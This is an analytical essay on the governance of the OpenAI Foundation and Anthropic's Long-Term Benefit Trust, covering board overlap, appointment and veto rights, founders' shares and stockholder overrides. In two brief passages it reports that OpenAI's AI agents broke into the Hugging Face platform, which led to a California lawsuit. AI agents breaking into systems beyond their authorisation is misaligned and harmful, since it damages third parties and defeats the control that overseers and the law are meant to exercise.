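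The company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training, so an employee of OpenAI Group helps to teach the directors when they must put the Foundation first. The resources clause is stronger, because the Foundation's board decides if the two organisations can't agree on what the Foundation needs, and the company can't end the arrangement without the Foundation's written consent. But the Foundation seems to have asked for little. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, and six months later Not For Private Gain could find neither a chief executive nor any staff working on oversight of the company. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and said that OpenAI Group was the part that "ensures safety".

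Taylor's description fits the Foundation's published activity, which is mostly grants, but omits the Foundation's most important legal powers. Eleven part-time Foundation directors without their own staff will depend on the company's managers for nearly everything they know when deciding whether to keep the company's directors.

### The same people on both boards

The Foundation's power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors is based on the idea that one group of people judges another, but the two boards have almost the same members. Everyone who has sat on OpenAI Group's board since the restructuring has also sat on the Foundation's.

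| Date | Foundation directors | Also on OpenAI Group's board | Foundation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 28, 2025 | 9 | 8 | 1 (Kolter) |
| After Larry Summers resigned in November 2025 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| After Vélez and Vince joined in July 2026 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Since Christiano joined in September 2026 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

If all eleven Foundation directors vote, removing someone from the company's board takes six votes. Even if Kolter and Christiano both favour removal, four of the nine directors who sit on both boards would have to vote against a colleague. Replacing the whole company board would require at least four people to vote to remove themselves. The Foundation's directors also choose their own successors, so no outsider can change this balance by appointing a new director. Apart from a court, only the shareholders can remove a company director against the wishes of these nine directors,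 and most of the shares belong to investors.

Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee who helped to organise Not For Private Gain, said at the time of the restructuring that the overlap significantly undermined the Foundation's power to hire and fire. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen went further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The dismissal of Altman in 2023 is evidence of at least an attempt, and the Safety and Security Committee has since delayed model releases. However, the directors who dismissed Altman did not answer to a second board. Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not reply when the news organisation CalMatters asked what would protect the Foundation's independence.

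A parent company and its subsidiary often share directors. This causes little legal difficulty when the parent owns every share, because the subsidiary's directors are supposed to run it for the parent's benefit. But the Foundation owns only about a quarter of OpenAI Group. In a 1983 case about the chemical company UOP, some of whose directors also worked for its majority owner, the Delaware Supreme Court held that people who serve on two boards owe full loyalty to both companies.

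On safety and security, OpenAI's agreements largely remove the legal conflict for directors who sit on both boards. The company's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on those issues, not shareholders' financial interests, so they have the same duty in both roles. The conflict remains when the Foundation and the company disagree on other issues. Suppose the Foundation wants twenty of the company's best researchers for a year to help it check on the company. The Foundation's board makes the final decision, but nine of its eleven members are also responsible for the company's research budget. The Foundation also plans to fund research on making society more resilient to AI, which could expose a fault in OpenAI's own models. Another case arose in 2026, when OpenAI reportedly proposed that AI companies each give the US government 5 percent of their equity. OpenAI has not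 said whether its share would come from new stock, which would dilute every holder, or from the Foundation's existing holding, which would not dilute the other investors.

Todor Markov, another former employee, was less pessimistic than Hedley. He argued in Obsolete that the overlap matters less because the Foundation's directors owe a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general can enforce. In principle, they could act if the directors kept someone on the company's board who was undermining the mission. They have also shown that they will go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026 after the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But it would be much harder to prove that directors breached their duty by failing to dismiss someone than to prove that a company failed to secure a computer system, and the attorneys general themselves accepted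 an arrangement in which all but two of the directors serve on both boards.

Not For Private Gain argued that if most of the shared directors feel more loyal to the company, the special shares mainly protect those directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The Financial Times reported in February 2025 that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a takeover bid by Musk. Blocking such a bid may also be good for the mission, but the voting rights would protect a board that neglected the mission just as well.

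### Paul Christiano's appointment

For the first ten months, Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, was the only director who sat on the Foundation's board but not the company's. The restructuring agreements made staying off the company's board a condition of his chairing the Safety and Security Committee. They also gave the chair the right to attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees, and to receive the same papers as the company's directors.

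The agreements gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director who sits only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had said that an existing director would "transition" off the company's board, and the California memorandum likewise refers to a "current" Foundation director. At the beginning of September, Not For Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI still had not named anyone. OpenAI had added Vélez and Vince in July, but to both boards.

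On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation filled the gap by appointing Christiano, who also joined the Safety and Security Committee. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. In that role, he will stay out of OpenAI matters and all model evaluations.

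OpenAI met the deadline seven weeks early by recruiting a newcomer, so nobody gave up a seat on the company's board. OpenAI Report Card, a critical review published a year after the restructuring, acknowledged that the appointment satisfied the agreement but called it "the bare minimum". It suggested that the appointment may have been a public relations move, since news of the Hugging Face break-in had come out in July.

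Christiano is an unlikely choice for a company that wanted a quiet director, although OpenAI had an obvious interest in good publicity. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control of AI at about 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He added that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

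Christiano's appointment strengthens the committee more than it changes the balance of the board. He has one of eleven votes on the Foundation's board and none on the company's. The agreements require two Foundation-only directors but don't specify who they must be, so the board could replace him with someone less critical and still comply. The memorandum guarantees access to the company's board meetings only to the committee's chair, so Christiano attends by OpenAI's choice.

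OpenAI Group's first report on its progress towards the mission would be the natural place to explain how directors handle their divided duties. Not For Private Gain asked that the report cover past conflicts, the decisions that followed, and whether the Foundation's board has its own lawyer. No report was publicly known by early December 2026, more than five weeks after the restructuring's anniversary. The memorandum requires reports "at least annually" but sets no date for the first, so OpenAI could argue it still has time. OpenAI also has not announced any change to either board since Christiano joined.

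### The case for shared directors

OpenAI says it put nearly all of the Foundation's directors on the company's board "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission, long-term incentives and commercial success aligned. The events of 2023 suggest a further reason for the overlap. Directors who sit on both boards see the company's budgets, product plans and staff complaints as they arise, and can use that knowledge when they act for the Foundation. A separate Foundation board might know little until something went wrong, then dismiss people abruptly and find, as in 2023, that staff and investors would not accept its decision.

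The risk is real, but a single board, half of it OpenAI employees, did not prevent it in 2023. Managers were not candid with the outside directors, who had no staff of their own to check what managers told them. Shared board membership does not solve either problem.

Foundation directors can also get information about the company without having a vote on its board. Kolter and Christiano already attend the company's board meetings as observers. If four of the nine shared directors gave up their company seats and became observers too, six of the Foundation's eleven directors would sit only on its board. Those six would be a majority and could remove a company director without any of them voting against a fellow member of the company's board. The other five would still sit on both boards, and the Foundation could appoint new people to the four empty company seats.

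A more independent Foundation would probably clash with the company more often, and some clashes would be mistakes. Investors might also pay less for shares in a company whose board could change suddenly. These are serious drawbacks for a business that needs enormous amounts of capital, but they come with any removal power that directors have reason to take seriously. OpenAI's present arrangement avoids most of them because the Foundation is unlikely to use the power.

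### What a stock market listing could change

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, linked the July appointments to a possible listing in 2027, and OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August that it could come sooner. A listing would not by itself end the Foundation's powers, which last as long as it keeps the Class N shares. It would require OpenAI to publish a prospectus that identifies the independent directors and the members of the main committees, and includes the company's charter and its most important contracts. These disclosures would answer several of the questions Not For Private Gain has been asking.

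Issuing new shares would, however, reduce the Foundation's stake and make it easier for investors to use their removal power. Not For Private Gain estimated that the stake may already have fallen from 26 to about 22.3 percent after OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. At that level, about 86 percent of the other shares would have to vote for removal, down from 90 percent. If the stake fell to 15 percent, 78 percent would be enough. The restructuring agreements would still matter after a listing, because OpenAI Group, as a controlled company, could probably skip most of the stock exchanges' independence rules.

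Investors or their bankers might ask for more, such as an ordinary vote on directors. OpenAI Group can't create new shares with such a vote unless the Foundation approves in writing, apart from some Class B common stock, for example to pay for an acquisition. The Foundation must also approve any change to the company's charter that would hurt the Class N shares in particular. Taking away the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors would normally involve these steps:

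1. OpenAI Group's board proposes an amendment to the charter.
2. The Foundation gives California's attorney general at least 21 days' written notice, with all the important facts.
3. The Foundation's board approves the amendment in writing.
4. The company's shareholders vote for it.

Nine people would vote at both the first and third steps. The attorney general could hire experts at the Foundation's expense and go to court, but the memorandum doesn't give the office a veto. The memorandum also doesn't mention the simplest route, in which the Foundation surrenders its Class N shares, although that would probably count as a change of control and require the same notice. As of September 2026, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the charter. It has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's powers over the board, and the Safety and Security Committee's contractual rights, will continue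 after a listing.

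## The trust that elects a majority of Anthropic's board

None of the trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is an Anthropic director, and together they can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors. By contrast, nine of the OpenAI Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company board they oversee. Formally, this makes Anthropic's trustees more independent judges of the board than the Foundation's directors are. But the trustees took years to use their full power, and a large enough vote of stockholders can change or abolish the Trust without the trustees' agreement.

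### A trust without beneficiaries

In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can sue if the trustees mismanage it. Delaware also allows purpose trusts, which have no beneficiaries and exist to pursue an aim. Anthropic's Trust is a purpose trust that holds the single Class T share and has the same aim as the company. The trustees must use their votes to ensure that Anthropic balances the three interests that a public benefit corporation's directors have to weigh. That aim does not require them to put safety ahead of profit in every case.

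John Morley, a Yale law professor, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, designed the Trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The Trust has no beneficiaries. According to their account on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the trust agreement lets the company enforce it, along with groups of stockholders who have held enough of the company's equity for long enough. Investors could therefore sue trustees for neglecting profit, but members of the public couldn't sue if the trustees neglected safety.

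The trustees can ask Anthropic for any information or resources that the Trust's purpose reasonably requires. The company may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential data or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. It must also notify the trustees before taking certain major steps. In *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran the website AI Lab Watch, described the charter then in force, which he had obtained from the State of Delaware. It required five days' notice before Anthropic sold or transferred stock carrying half or more of the votes. Stein-Perlman would have preferred a threshold of 2 percent. In its safety policy at the time, Anthropic also promised to give the trustees prompt results from its tests for dangerous capabilities and a quarterly report on whether it was keeping its commitments.

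### Who the trustees are

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a yearlong search. Since then, sitting trustees have elected new ones, which makes the Trust self-perpetuating, like OpenAI's nonprofit board. The trustees must consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive about candidates and consider their views, but they make the choice themselves. Trustees serve one-year terms, which can be renewed. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, has served since the beginning.

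| Trustee | Background when appointed | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Neil "Buddy" Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Since 2023 |
| Jason Matheny | Head of the research organisation RAND | 2023 |
| Paul Christiano | AI alignment researcher | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Kanika Bahl | Head of the development charity Evidence Action | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US | 2023 to January 2026 |
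| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Since 2025 |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | Head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | January to summer 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Economist and former chair of the Federal Reserve | Since July 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist and former dean of science | Since October 2026 |

Matheny left in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work. Christiano left to lead AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute. The other trustees didn't replace either of them until 2025, so for more than a year three people could choose Anthropic's directors. The Trust has not had its full five members since Matheny left. The latest appointee is Chris Stubbs (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Fortune). He filled one of two vacancies, according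 to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which leaves four trustees.

Trustees hold no equity in Anthropic and take no share of its profits. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that they are paid only for their time and service. This makes it easier for them to support a decision that costs investors money, but they may still want to work for the company. Cuéllar became Anthropic's first global affairs chief in August 2026, as Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief* reported. He had been a trustee only since January. There is no evidence that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but requiring trustees to wait a year or two before joining management would remove that doubt.

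### From one seat to a majority

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two from July 2024 and three, a majority, from November 2024. The charter set the last stage for May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board found that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic's fundraising brought that stage forward by two and a half years.

The trustees used that right slowly. The table counts Chris Liddell as the Trust's choice, which some observers have disputed.

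| Date | Change to the board | Directors in office | Chosen by the Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Jay Kreps joined; Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy left | 4 | 1 |
| May 2025 | Reed Hastings joined | 5 | 2 |
| February 2026 | Liddell joined | 6 | 3 |
| April 2026 | Vas Narasimhan joined | 7 | 4 |
| May 2026 | Kreps left | 6 | 3 |

According to Stein-Perlman, the Trust was supposed to elect its first director in September 2023, so Kreps joined about eight months late. Hastings joined ten months after the Trust gained the right to a second seat. Narasimhan, whose appointment gave Trust-elected directors a majority, joined seventeen months after the Trust gained the right to elect one.

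Anthropic could reply that it had promised only that the Trust would elect a majority within four years, and that it met this deadline a year early. A right to choose directors also doesn't oblige trustees to replace people they are happy with. But one reason Anthropic gave for the gradual handover was that checks matter more as a company's effects on society grow. Its models became far more capable between November 2024 and April 2026, while directors the Trust had not chosen held at least half of the filled seats.

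### Who counted towards the majority

On April 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority of the board. The board had seven members, so a majority required four Trust appointees. Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with appointing Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, so the fourth had to be either Liddell or Daniela Amodei.

Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, first assumed it was Liddell, although the company had not said who appointed him. Stein-Perlman thought Daniela Amodei was more likely. He believed that she had held a seat elected by the common stockholders, that the Trust had gained control of that seat in November 2024, and that the trustees had left her in it, but he didn't recall a clean source for this. His explanation persuaded Kingston.

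Either version gives the Trust four of the seven directors, but they can't both be right. If Liddell and Daniela Amodei both counted, the Trust would have had four of six directors in February, and the April announcement would have been two months late. The list that loops published in October favours Liddell. It names Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as the Class T directors and shows the fourth Class T seat as empty, so Daniela Amodei did not hold one by then. Anthropic could have moved the two of them between seats before the listing, but the simpler explanation is that the Trust chose Liddell in February.

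The Trust is supposed to be a check on management, so a majority that depended on the chief executive's sister would have been only nominal.

Even on the more favorable reading, the majority chosen by the Trust lasted 38 days. Kreps left on May 22, leaving three directors chosen by the Trust and three others. Under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive could break a tie, so the Trust's directors could no longer carry a vote alone. The trustees had the right to elect a fourth director, but the seat was still empty in October as Anthropic prepared to go public. While it is vacant, the Trust's directors need someone else's support to dismiss the chief executive.

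### The founders' share after the listing

The founders' Class F share belongs to a separate company, Founder LLC, whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. According to Financial Express, each founder who remains a member has one vote on how to use the share, so four of the seven can direct 50.1 percent of the general vote. The Amodeis would need two of the other founders to vote with them.

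The founders' 50.1% of the votes fills the three seats that the Trust doesn't control and decides shareholder proposals and most other matters put to a general vote. Anthropic warned investors that the structure could hinder an unwanted merger, a takeover offer or an attempt to remove directors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*. The founders can't elect or remove the Trust's Class T directors. They also can't easily outnumber those directors by adding seats, since NDTV Profit describes the Class T directors as a majority of all authorised seats. However, one of the four Class T directors also needs the nominating committee's consent.

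Unlike Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's founders do not lose votes when they part with stock. Each has pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and they can do so while keeping the same 50.1 percent. They could therefore keep their votes after giving up nearly all of their financial interest in the company.

The founders' control has no end date. It lapses if Founder LLC has fewer than three founders for 90 days, as Lichtenberg reported in Fortune, so five of the seven would have to leave. If three stayed, two of them could presumably direct the share. Once the share is gone and the board has staggered terms, ordinary stockholders can elect the directors the founders used to choose, but only some of them in any one year.

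Staggered terms will add little protection against a hostile takeover while the Trust exists, because a buyer who won all the other seats would still have a minority of the board. They could even weaken the Trust. Under Delaware's default rule, stockholders can remove directors of a staggered board only for cause, such as serious misconduct. Unless the charter says otherwise, trustees who lost confidence in a director they had elected might have to wait up to three years to replace that person. Much of the Trust's influence depends on its right to remove directors, so it is worth checking that right in the charter.

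According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the prospectus also considers what would happen if the Class T stock ceased to exist or passed to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions. This protection is weak because only stockholders can sue over how directors of a public benefit corporation weigh its purposes.

### How stockholders can overrule the Trust

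The best-known criticism of the Trust is *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (Stein-Perlman, 2024). Anthropic had disclosed that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could change the Trust without its consent, but had not said how large or published the trust agreement. Stein-Perlman argued that this power could have an effect even if stockholders never used it, because trustees who expected to be overruled might never do anything stockholders disliked. He also thought Anthropic's silence suggested the details would look bad.

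Soon afterwards he read the charter and published the rules. From November 2025, stockholders could change the charter's provisions on the Trust in one of two ways:

- Holders of 85 percent of the votes agreed, not counting the Trust's own share or preferred stock without votes.
- Three groups agreed separately: holders of 75 percent of the founders' voting common stock, holders of half of the Series A preferred stock (issued in an early funding round), and holders of 75 percent of the other voting preferred stock.

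Before November 2025 the threshold was lower, at 75 percent of the votes or a simple majority of each group. The seven founders own almost equal amounts of stock, so the 75 percent requirement probably meant that six of them had to agree. Amazon and Google had no say because their shares carried no votes. Such a change also needed the approval of at least three quarters of the directors, which means four on a board of five, so two of the Trust's three directors could have blocked it.

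These details weaken the claim that the Trust was powerless. Stein-Perlman himself later called the threshold "super reasonable", although he could not work out who held how many votes. He had also worried that stockholders might use their right to enforce the trust agreement to get around the trustees. Someone independent told him that such provisions are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trustees break the rules. This reassured him but did not fully convince him. His main remaining request was that Anthropic publish the agreement, or at least let an outsider read it and report any serious concerns.

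It is unconfirmed whether the 85 percent figure still applies after the listing. The old formula must have changed in part, because preferred stock normally turns into common stock when a company goes public, which would leave no Series A holders to vote as a group. If 85 percent still applied and the founders' 50.1 percent counted towards it, the change would need the founders' support and about 70 percent of all the other votes.

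In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the new rules as giving the founders an easier way to overrule the Trust, which he concludes they can do together with the employees. He reports that the votes of employees' Class E shares are almost entirely proportional to the stock that employees have pledged to charity. If changing the Trust is one of the few matters on which these shares can vote, Anthropic's own managers and staff are the people best placed to overrule the trustees.

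That would be a significant shift from the original design, in which the stockholders' override mainly protected investors. If Dario Amodei were dismissed, Anthropic staff who objected could threaten to leave, as OpenAI employees did in 2023, and might also be able to vote with the founders to weaken the body behind the dismissal.

Morley and colleagues had defended the override before Stein-Perlman wrote, calling it a "failsafe" that protects stockholders against the trustees. They noted that the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. The Trust was new and nobody knew how it would work, so they wanted a way to correct mistakes. The trustees could also agree changes with the stockholders or, until the Trust gained its right to elect a majority of the board, with the board.

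Some override is sensible because the trustees choose their own successors. Without one, a Trust that fell into the wrong hands could control most of the board indefinitely. But the people who can overrule the trustees are the ones whose interests the Trust exists to balance against everyone else's. A high threshold reduces this problem if it requires agreement between groups that want different things. Founders and employees of the same company may want much the same thing, especially when trustees are threatening to replace its leaders. The listing does help in one respect, since stockholders could no longer quietly change the charter's provisions on the Trust. A public company has to publish its charter and promptly disclose amendments. The trust agreement may still be harder to see.

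### Whether the Trust knows enough about AI safety

The trustees' expertise has changed along with their number. Stein-Perlman considered Matheny and Christiano the two AI safety experts among the first five, and both had left by April 2024. The newer trustees specialise in national security, law, economics and physics. Kingston thought the trustees might represent foreign policy and economic disruption well, but the risk of people losing control of AI less well. As a partial exception, he noted that Bernanke had endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the Trust looks like a good governance body and not an AI safety body.

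Stubbs, a scientist, was appointed after Kingston's comments. He belongs to JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, and has written about research that is hard to reproduce because AI models can answer the same question differently. That experience is useful for judging test results, though it is not closely related to alignment research.

The directors the Trust has chosen also come from outside the field. Kreps and Hastings built technology companies, Liddell was chief financial officer of Microsoft and General Motors, and Narasimhan runs a drug company. Daniela Amodei justified choosing Narasimhan by citing his record of getting new medicines safely to patients in a heavily regulated industry. Her argument is reasonable, because a drug company's leaders must often decide whether evidence of safety is good enough to launch a product. Trustees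 also don't evaluate models themselves. They need to recognise people who will ask hard questions, and they can request help from Anthropic's staff.

But depending on Anthropic's staff for technical judgement is a problem when the dispute is with Anthropic's management. Anthropic said in 2023 that it expected the Trust to concentrate on extreme events, such as whether the company properly checks future models for catastrophic risks. On that subject, a trustee or director who can judge the evidence without help is hard to replace. OpenAI's Foundation is much less separate from the company it oversees, but its board now has two such people, including Christiano, who left the Trust in 2024. The Trust has one open place among its trustees and another among the directors it elects, so it could fill this gap without asking anyone to leave.

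## Veto rights over directors and over decisions

Anthropic's trustees can fill the vacancy among themselves whenever they agree on someone. The vacancy on the company's board is harder to fill, because the board's nominating committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, can apparently refuse the Trust's candidate. This veto is much weaker than the power to choose a director, but it can still affect who controls the board.

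### What happens without agreement

The holder of an appointment right can fill a board seat, while the holder of a veto right can only prolong the search. If the Trust proposed ten candidates and the committee refused them all, the committee would still have put nobody on the board. The committee's power depends on what happens by default while the two sides disagree.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978), by Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal, models a vote on public spending. An official proposes a budget, and voters can either accept it or fall back on an amount fixed in advance. The worse the fallback is for voters, the further the proposed budget can exceed what they want and still pass.

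When a veto blocks a candidate for a board seat, the result depends on how the seat came open. A Delaware director whose term expires stays until a successor is elected, so a veto over successors can keep the old director in place for years. After a resignation, the same veto keeps the seat empty. At OpenAI in 2023, three of the six directors could block any candidate, and because seats stayed empty, four people were able to dismiss Altman.

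### Who chooses Anthropic's seventh director

Most coverage of Anthropic's listing said the Trust elects a majority of the board, or four of the seven directors. But the Associated Press reported that the Trust elects three directors, other stockholders elect three, and the Trust nominates the seventh, whose appointment or removal requires the nominating committee's consent.

The prospectus is consistent with both versions. Anthropic writes on the cover that the Trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", who hold a majority of the authorised seats. The word "generally" leaves room for an exception, and Mowshowitz calls one of these seats "trickier" than the others. So the Trust formally elects all four Class T directors, but it needs the committee's agreement for one of them.

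The effect of the committee's veto depends on its membership. The Reuters report carried by KSL names only one member, Daniela Amodei. A Delaware committee normally decides by majority vote, so she could block a nominee alone on a committee of two but would need one ally on a committee of three. If the other two members were Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, both chosen by the Trust, they could outvote her. If one of them were Yasmin Razavi, she and Amodei, neither of whom the Trust chose, could refuse its candidate. The full board normally appoints committee members, so an evenly divided board could not change the committee.

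Daniela Amodei can stay on the committee because Anthropic, as a controlled company, is exempt from Nasdaq's independence rule. KSL attributes this status to the Trust's power over the board. If KSL is right, the Trust's voting power allows a founder to sit on the committee that can turn down the Trust's candidate. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) links the exemption to the founders' share instead. The first draft of the prospectus did not include that share and left control with the Trust.

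It is unclear when the consent rule began. In describing the charter in force in early October, loops mentioned four directors elected by the Trust and no consent rule, but suspected that a private voting agreement might limit the Trust's choices. If the rule began with the listing, the trustees could have filled Jay Kreps's seat without anyone's consent for more than five months after he left in May.

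### Four votes to three, or three to three

The table counts votes on a board where Hastings, Liddell and Vas Narasimhan all vote one way and Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Razavi all vote the other. This is the extreme case, because real directors often vote with members of the opposing group.

| Seventh seat | Motion from the Trust's three directors | Motion from the other three |
|---|---|---|
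| Filled by someone who sides with the Trust's directors | Passes, 4 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 4 |
| Filled by someone who sides with the others | Fails, 3 to 4 | Passes, 4 to 3 |
| Empty, and tied motions fail | Fails, 3 to 3 | Fails, 3 to 3 |
| Empty, and the chief executive breaks ties | Fails | Passes |

The last row describes the charter in force in October, which Anthropic was expected to amend again just before the listing. The tie-break did not apply when the chief executive had a conflict of interest, so Dario Amodei could not have used it in a vote on his own dismissal, but he would not have needed it because a tied motion fails.

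He could even abstain and keep his job, since three votes are not a majority of the six directors present. If he left the meeting, three votes out of five would be enough to dismiss him.

An empty seat usually favours the managers, even when tied motions fail, because they can keep running the business day to day while the board is deadlocked. If the Trust's directors wanted to stop the release of a model, they would have to pass a motion, and a 3–3 vote would let the release go ahead. If the company's rules required the board to approve each release beforehand, a tie would stop it.

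Some decisions need the board's approval, including issuing stock and agreeing to a merger. While the seventh seat is empty, the Trust's three directors could block the managers on these decisions and might win concessions in return for their votes. If the seat were filled by someone who sided with the managers, the managers could outvote them 4 to 3. The trustees may therefore have good reason to leave the seat empty if they doubt a candidate the committee would accept.

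The vacancy also weakens the Trust's right to advance notice of certain major steps. Under the October charter, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Loops presumed the notice was meant to let the Trust's directors block actions the Trust disliked. Three of six directors can do this only if the action needs a board vote or they persuade a colleague.

### When both sides would accept a nominee

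A nominee gets the seat only if the Trust and the committee each prefer that person to an empty seat. Write *T*(*x*) for the value of candidate *x* to the Trust and *C*(*x*) for the value to the committee, with *T*(empty) and *C*(empty) for the vacancy. The candidate can be appointed when

*T*(*x*) > *T*(empty) and *C*(*x*) > *C*(empty).

Because the Trust makes the nomination, it can pick whichever of these candidates it likes best. Suppose four people are available, with these values out of ten:

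| Candidate | Value to the Trust | Value to the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of the company's safety work | 9 | 2 |
| Former regulator | 7 | 5 |
| Software executive | 5 | 8 |
| Old friend of the founders | 1 | 9 |

If an empty seat is worth 4 to each side, both would accept the regulator or the executive, and the Trust nominates the regulator. If the committee instead values the vacancy at 6, perhaps because the chief executive can break ties, it refuses the regulator, and the Trust has to settle for the executive. If the committee values the vacancy at 8 or more, no candidate satisfies both sides and the seat stays empty. If it badly wanted a full board and valued the vacancy at only 1, it would accept even the critic.

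The Trust could avoid some of this by appointing the critic to one of its other three seats and offering the committee the executive for the seventh. The consent rule therefore does little to keep a particular kind of person off the board. It mainly limits the Trust's ability to assemble four directors who would vote its way in a serious dispute.

Once the seventh director takes office, the Trust can't remove that director without the committee's consent, so a disagreement now keeps the director in place. A mistaken appointment would be hard to undo, which gives the trustees another reason for caution.

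The best argument for the rule is that a director whom neither side can dismiss alone may be freer than anyone else on the board to judge a dispute on its merits. Many start-ups have a similar seat, which founders and investors fill by agreement. The rule would also make it harder for the Trust to take over the company if the wrong people gained control of it. The drawback is that the Trust's majority, which Anthropic presented as a central safeguard, depends on a committee that includes a senior manager.

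Anthropic planned more carefully for deadlocks among its founders. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, Lichtenberg explains, its votes are split in the same proportions as the public's. The company could adopt a similar rule for the seventh seat, such as letting the Trust's nominee take office unless the committee gives written reasons for refusing within sixty days. It could also let the committee choose from three names proposed by the Trust. Either rule would leave the committee a say and make a long vacancy less likely.

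### Investors' vetoes over decisions

Investors in young companies often care more about blocking a few harmful decisions than about running the business, so they bargain for protective provisions, which list actions the company can't take without their consent. A typical list covers selling the company, creating shares that rank ahead of theirs, and changing the charter to their disadvantage. If they refuse consent, the company carries on as before, which suits investors who want to protect an existing investment.

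Anthropic used to give a limited veto over some decisions to the director elected by its preferred stockholders, a seat Razavi held. Under earlier versions of the charter, loops reports, matters listed in a separate, unpublished agreement needed the approval of either that director or 61 percent of the board. Three votes on a board of five are 60 percent, so reaching the threshold took four. On a full board of seven, four votes are 57 percent, so it would have taken five. A bare majority made up of Trust-elected directors therefore could not have approved a listed matter without the investors' director or at least one more vote.

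By October 2026 the charter no longer contained this rule, and the one that remained was weaker. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of stock, such as stock for a new employee option plan, without the agreement of the investors' director, anti-dilution provisions took effect. These usually let preferred shares convert into more common shares, at the expense of the other holders. The director could therefore make issuing the stock more expensive but could not block it. Loops thought the unpublished investors' rights agreement probably gave the director further powers. Such rights often end when a company lists its shares.

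Microsoft had a stronger position at OpenAI in 2025. According to press reports that year, OpenAI's restructuring could not go ahead without Microsoft's agreement, and SoftBank could reduce its planned investment if the restructuring was not complete by the end of the year. A delay would therefore have hurt OpenAI more than Microsoft. The two companies agreed on new terms in time.

A board has its own veto over mergers because Delaware law requires directors to approve a merger before stockholders vote on it. This veto can be hard to use when a buyer offers a very high price. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, the Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argued that Elon Musk bid so far above Twitter's value, as its advisers saw it, that refusing would have breached the directors' duties, even if they thought him the wrong owner. Directors of a public benefit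 corporation can weigh other interests as well as price. At Anthropic, three of the six directors could block a merger while the seventh seat is empty, so the vacancy helps opponents of a sale.

### Contracts that tie a board's hands

Companies can put a veto in the charter, which stockholders vote on and anyone can read, or in a private contract. For decades, lawyers assumed that either was valid. A Delaware judge challenged that assumption in a ruling on a contract between the investment bank Moelis & Company and its founder, Ken Moelis.

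The bank had signed the contract around the time it listed its shares in 2014. The contract required the board to get Moelis's written consent before taking eighteen kinds of action, which together covered most of what a board does. A pension fund that owned stock in the bank sued in 2023. In February 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that the consent rights were invalid, because Delaware law gives the board the job of managing the company unless the statute or the charter provides otherwise. He also struck down some of the terms on board seats, including a promise that the board would recommend Moelis's candidates to stockholders, but the founder could still name candidates.

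Laster distinguished between ordinary commercial contracts and contracts about who governs the company. A lender can forbid a borrower to take on more debt, but the borrower's directors remain in charge. Moelis's contract had no commercial purpose of that kind and mainly moved the board's power to him. Laster added that Moelis's company could have lawfully achieved much the same result by putting the rights in its charter, for example through a special preferred share.

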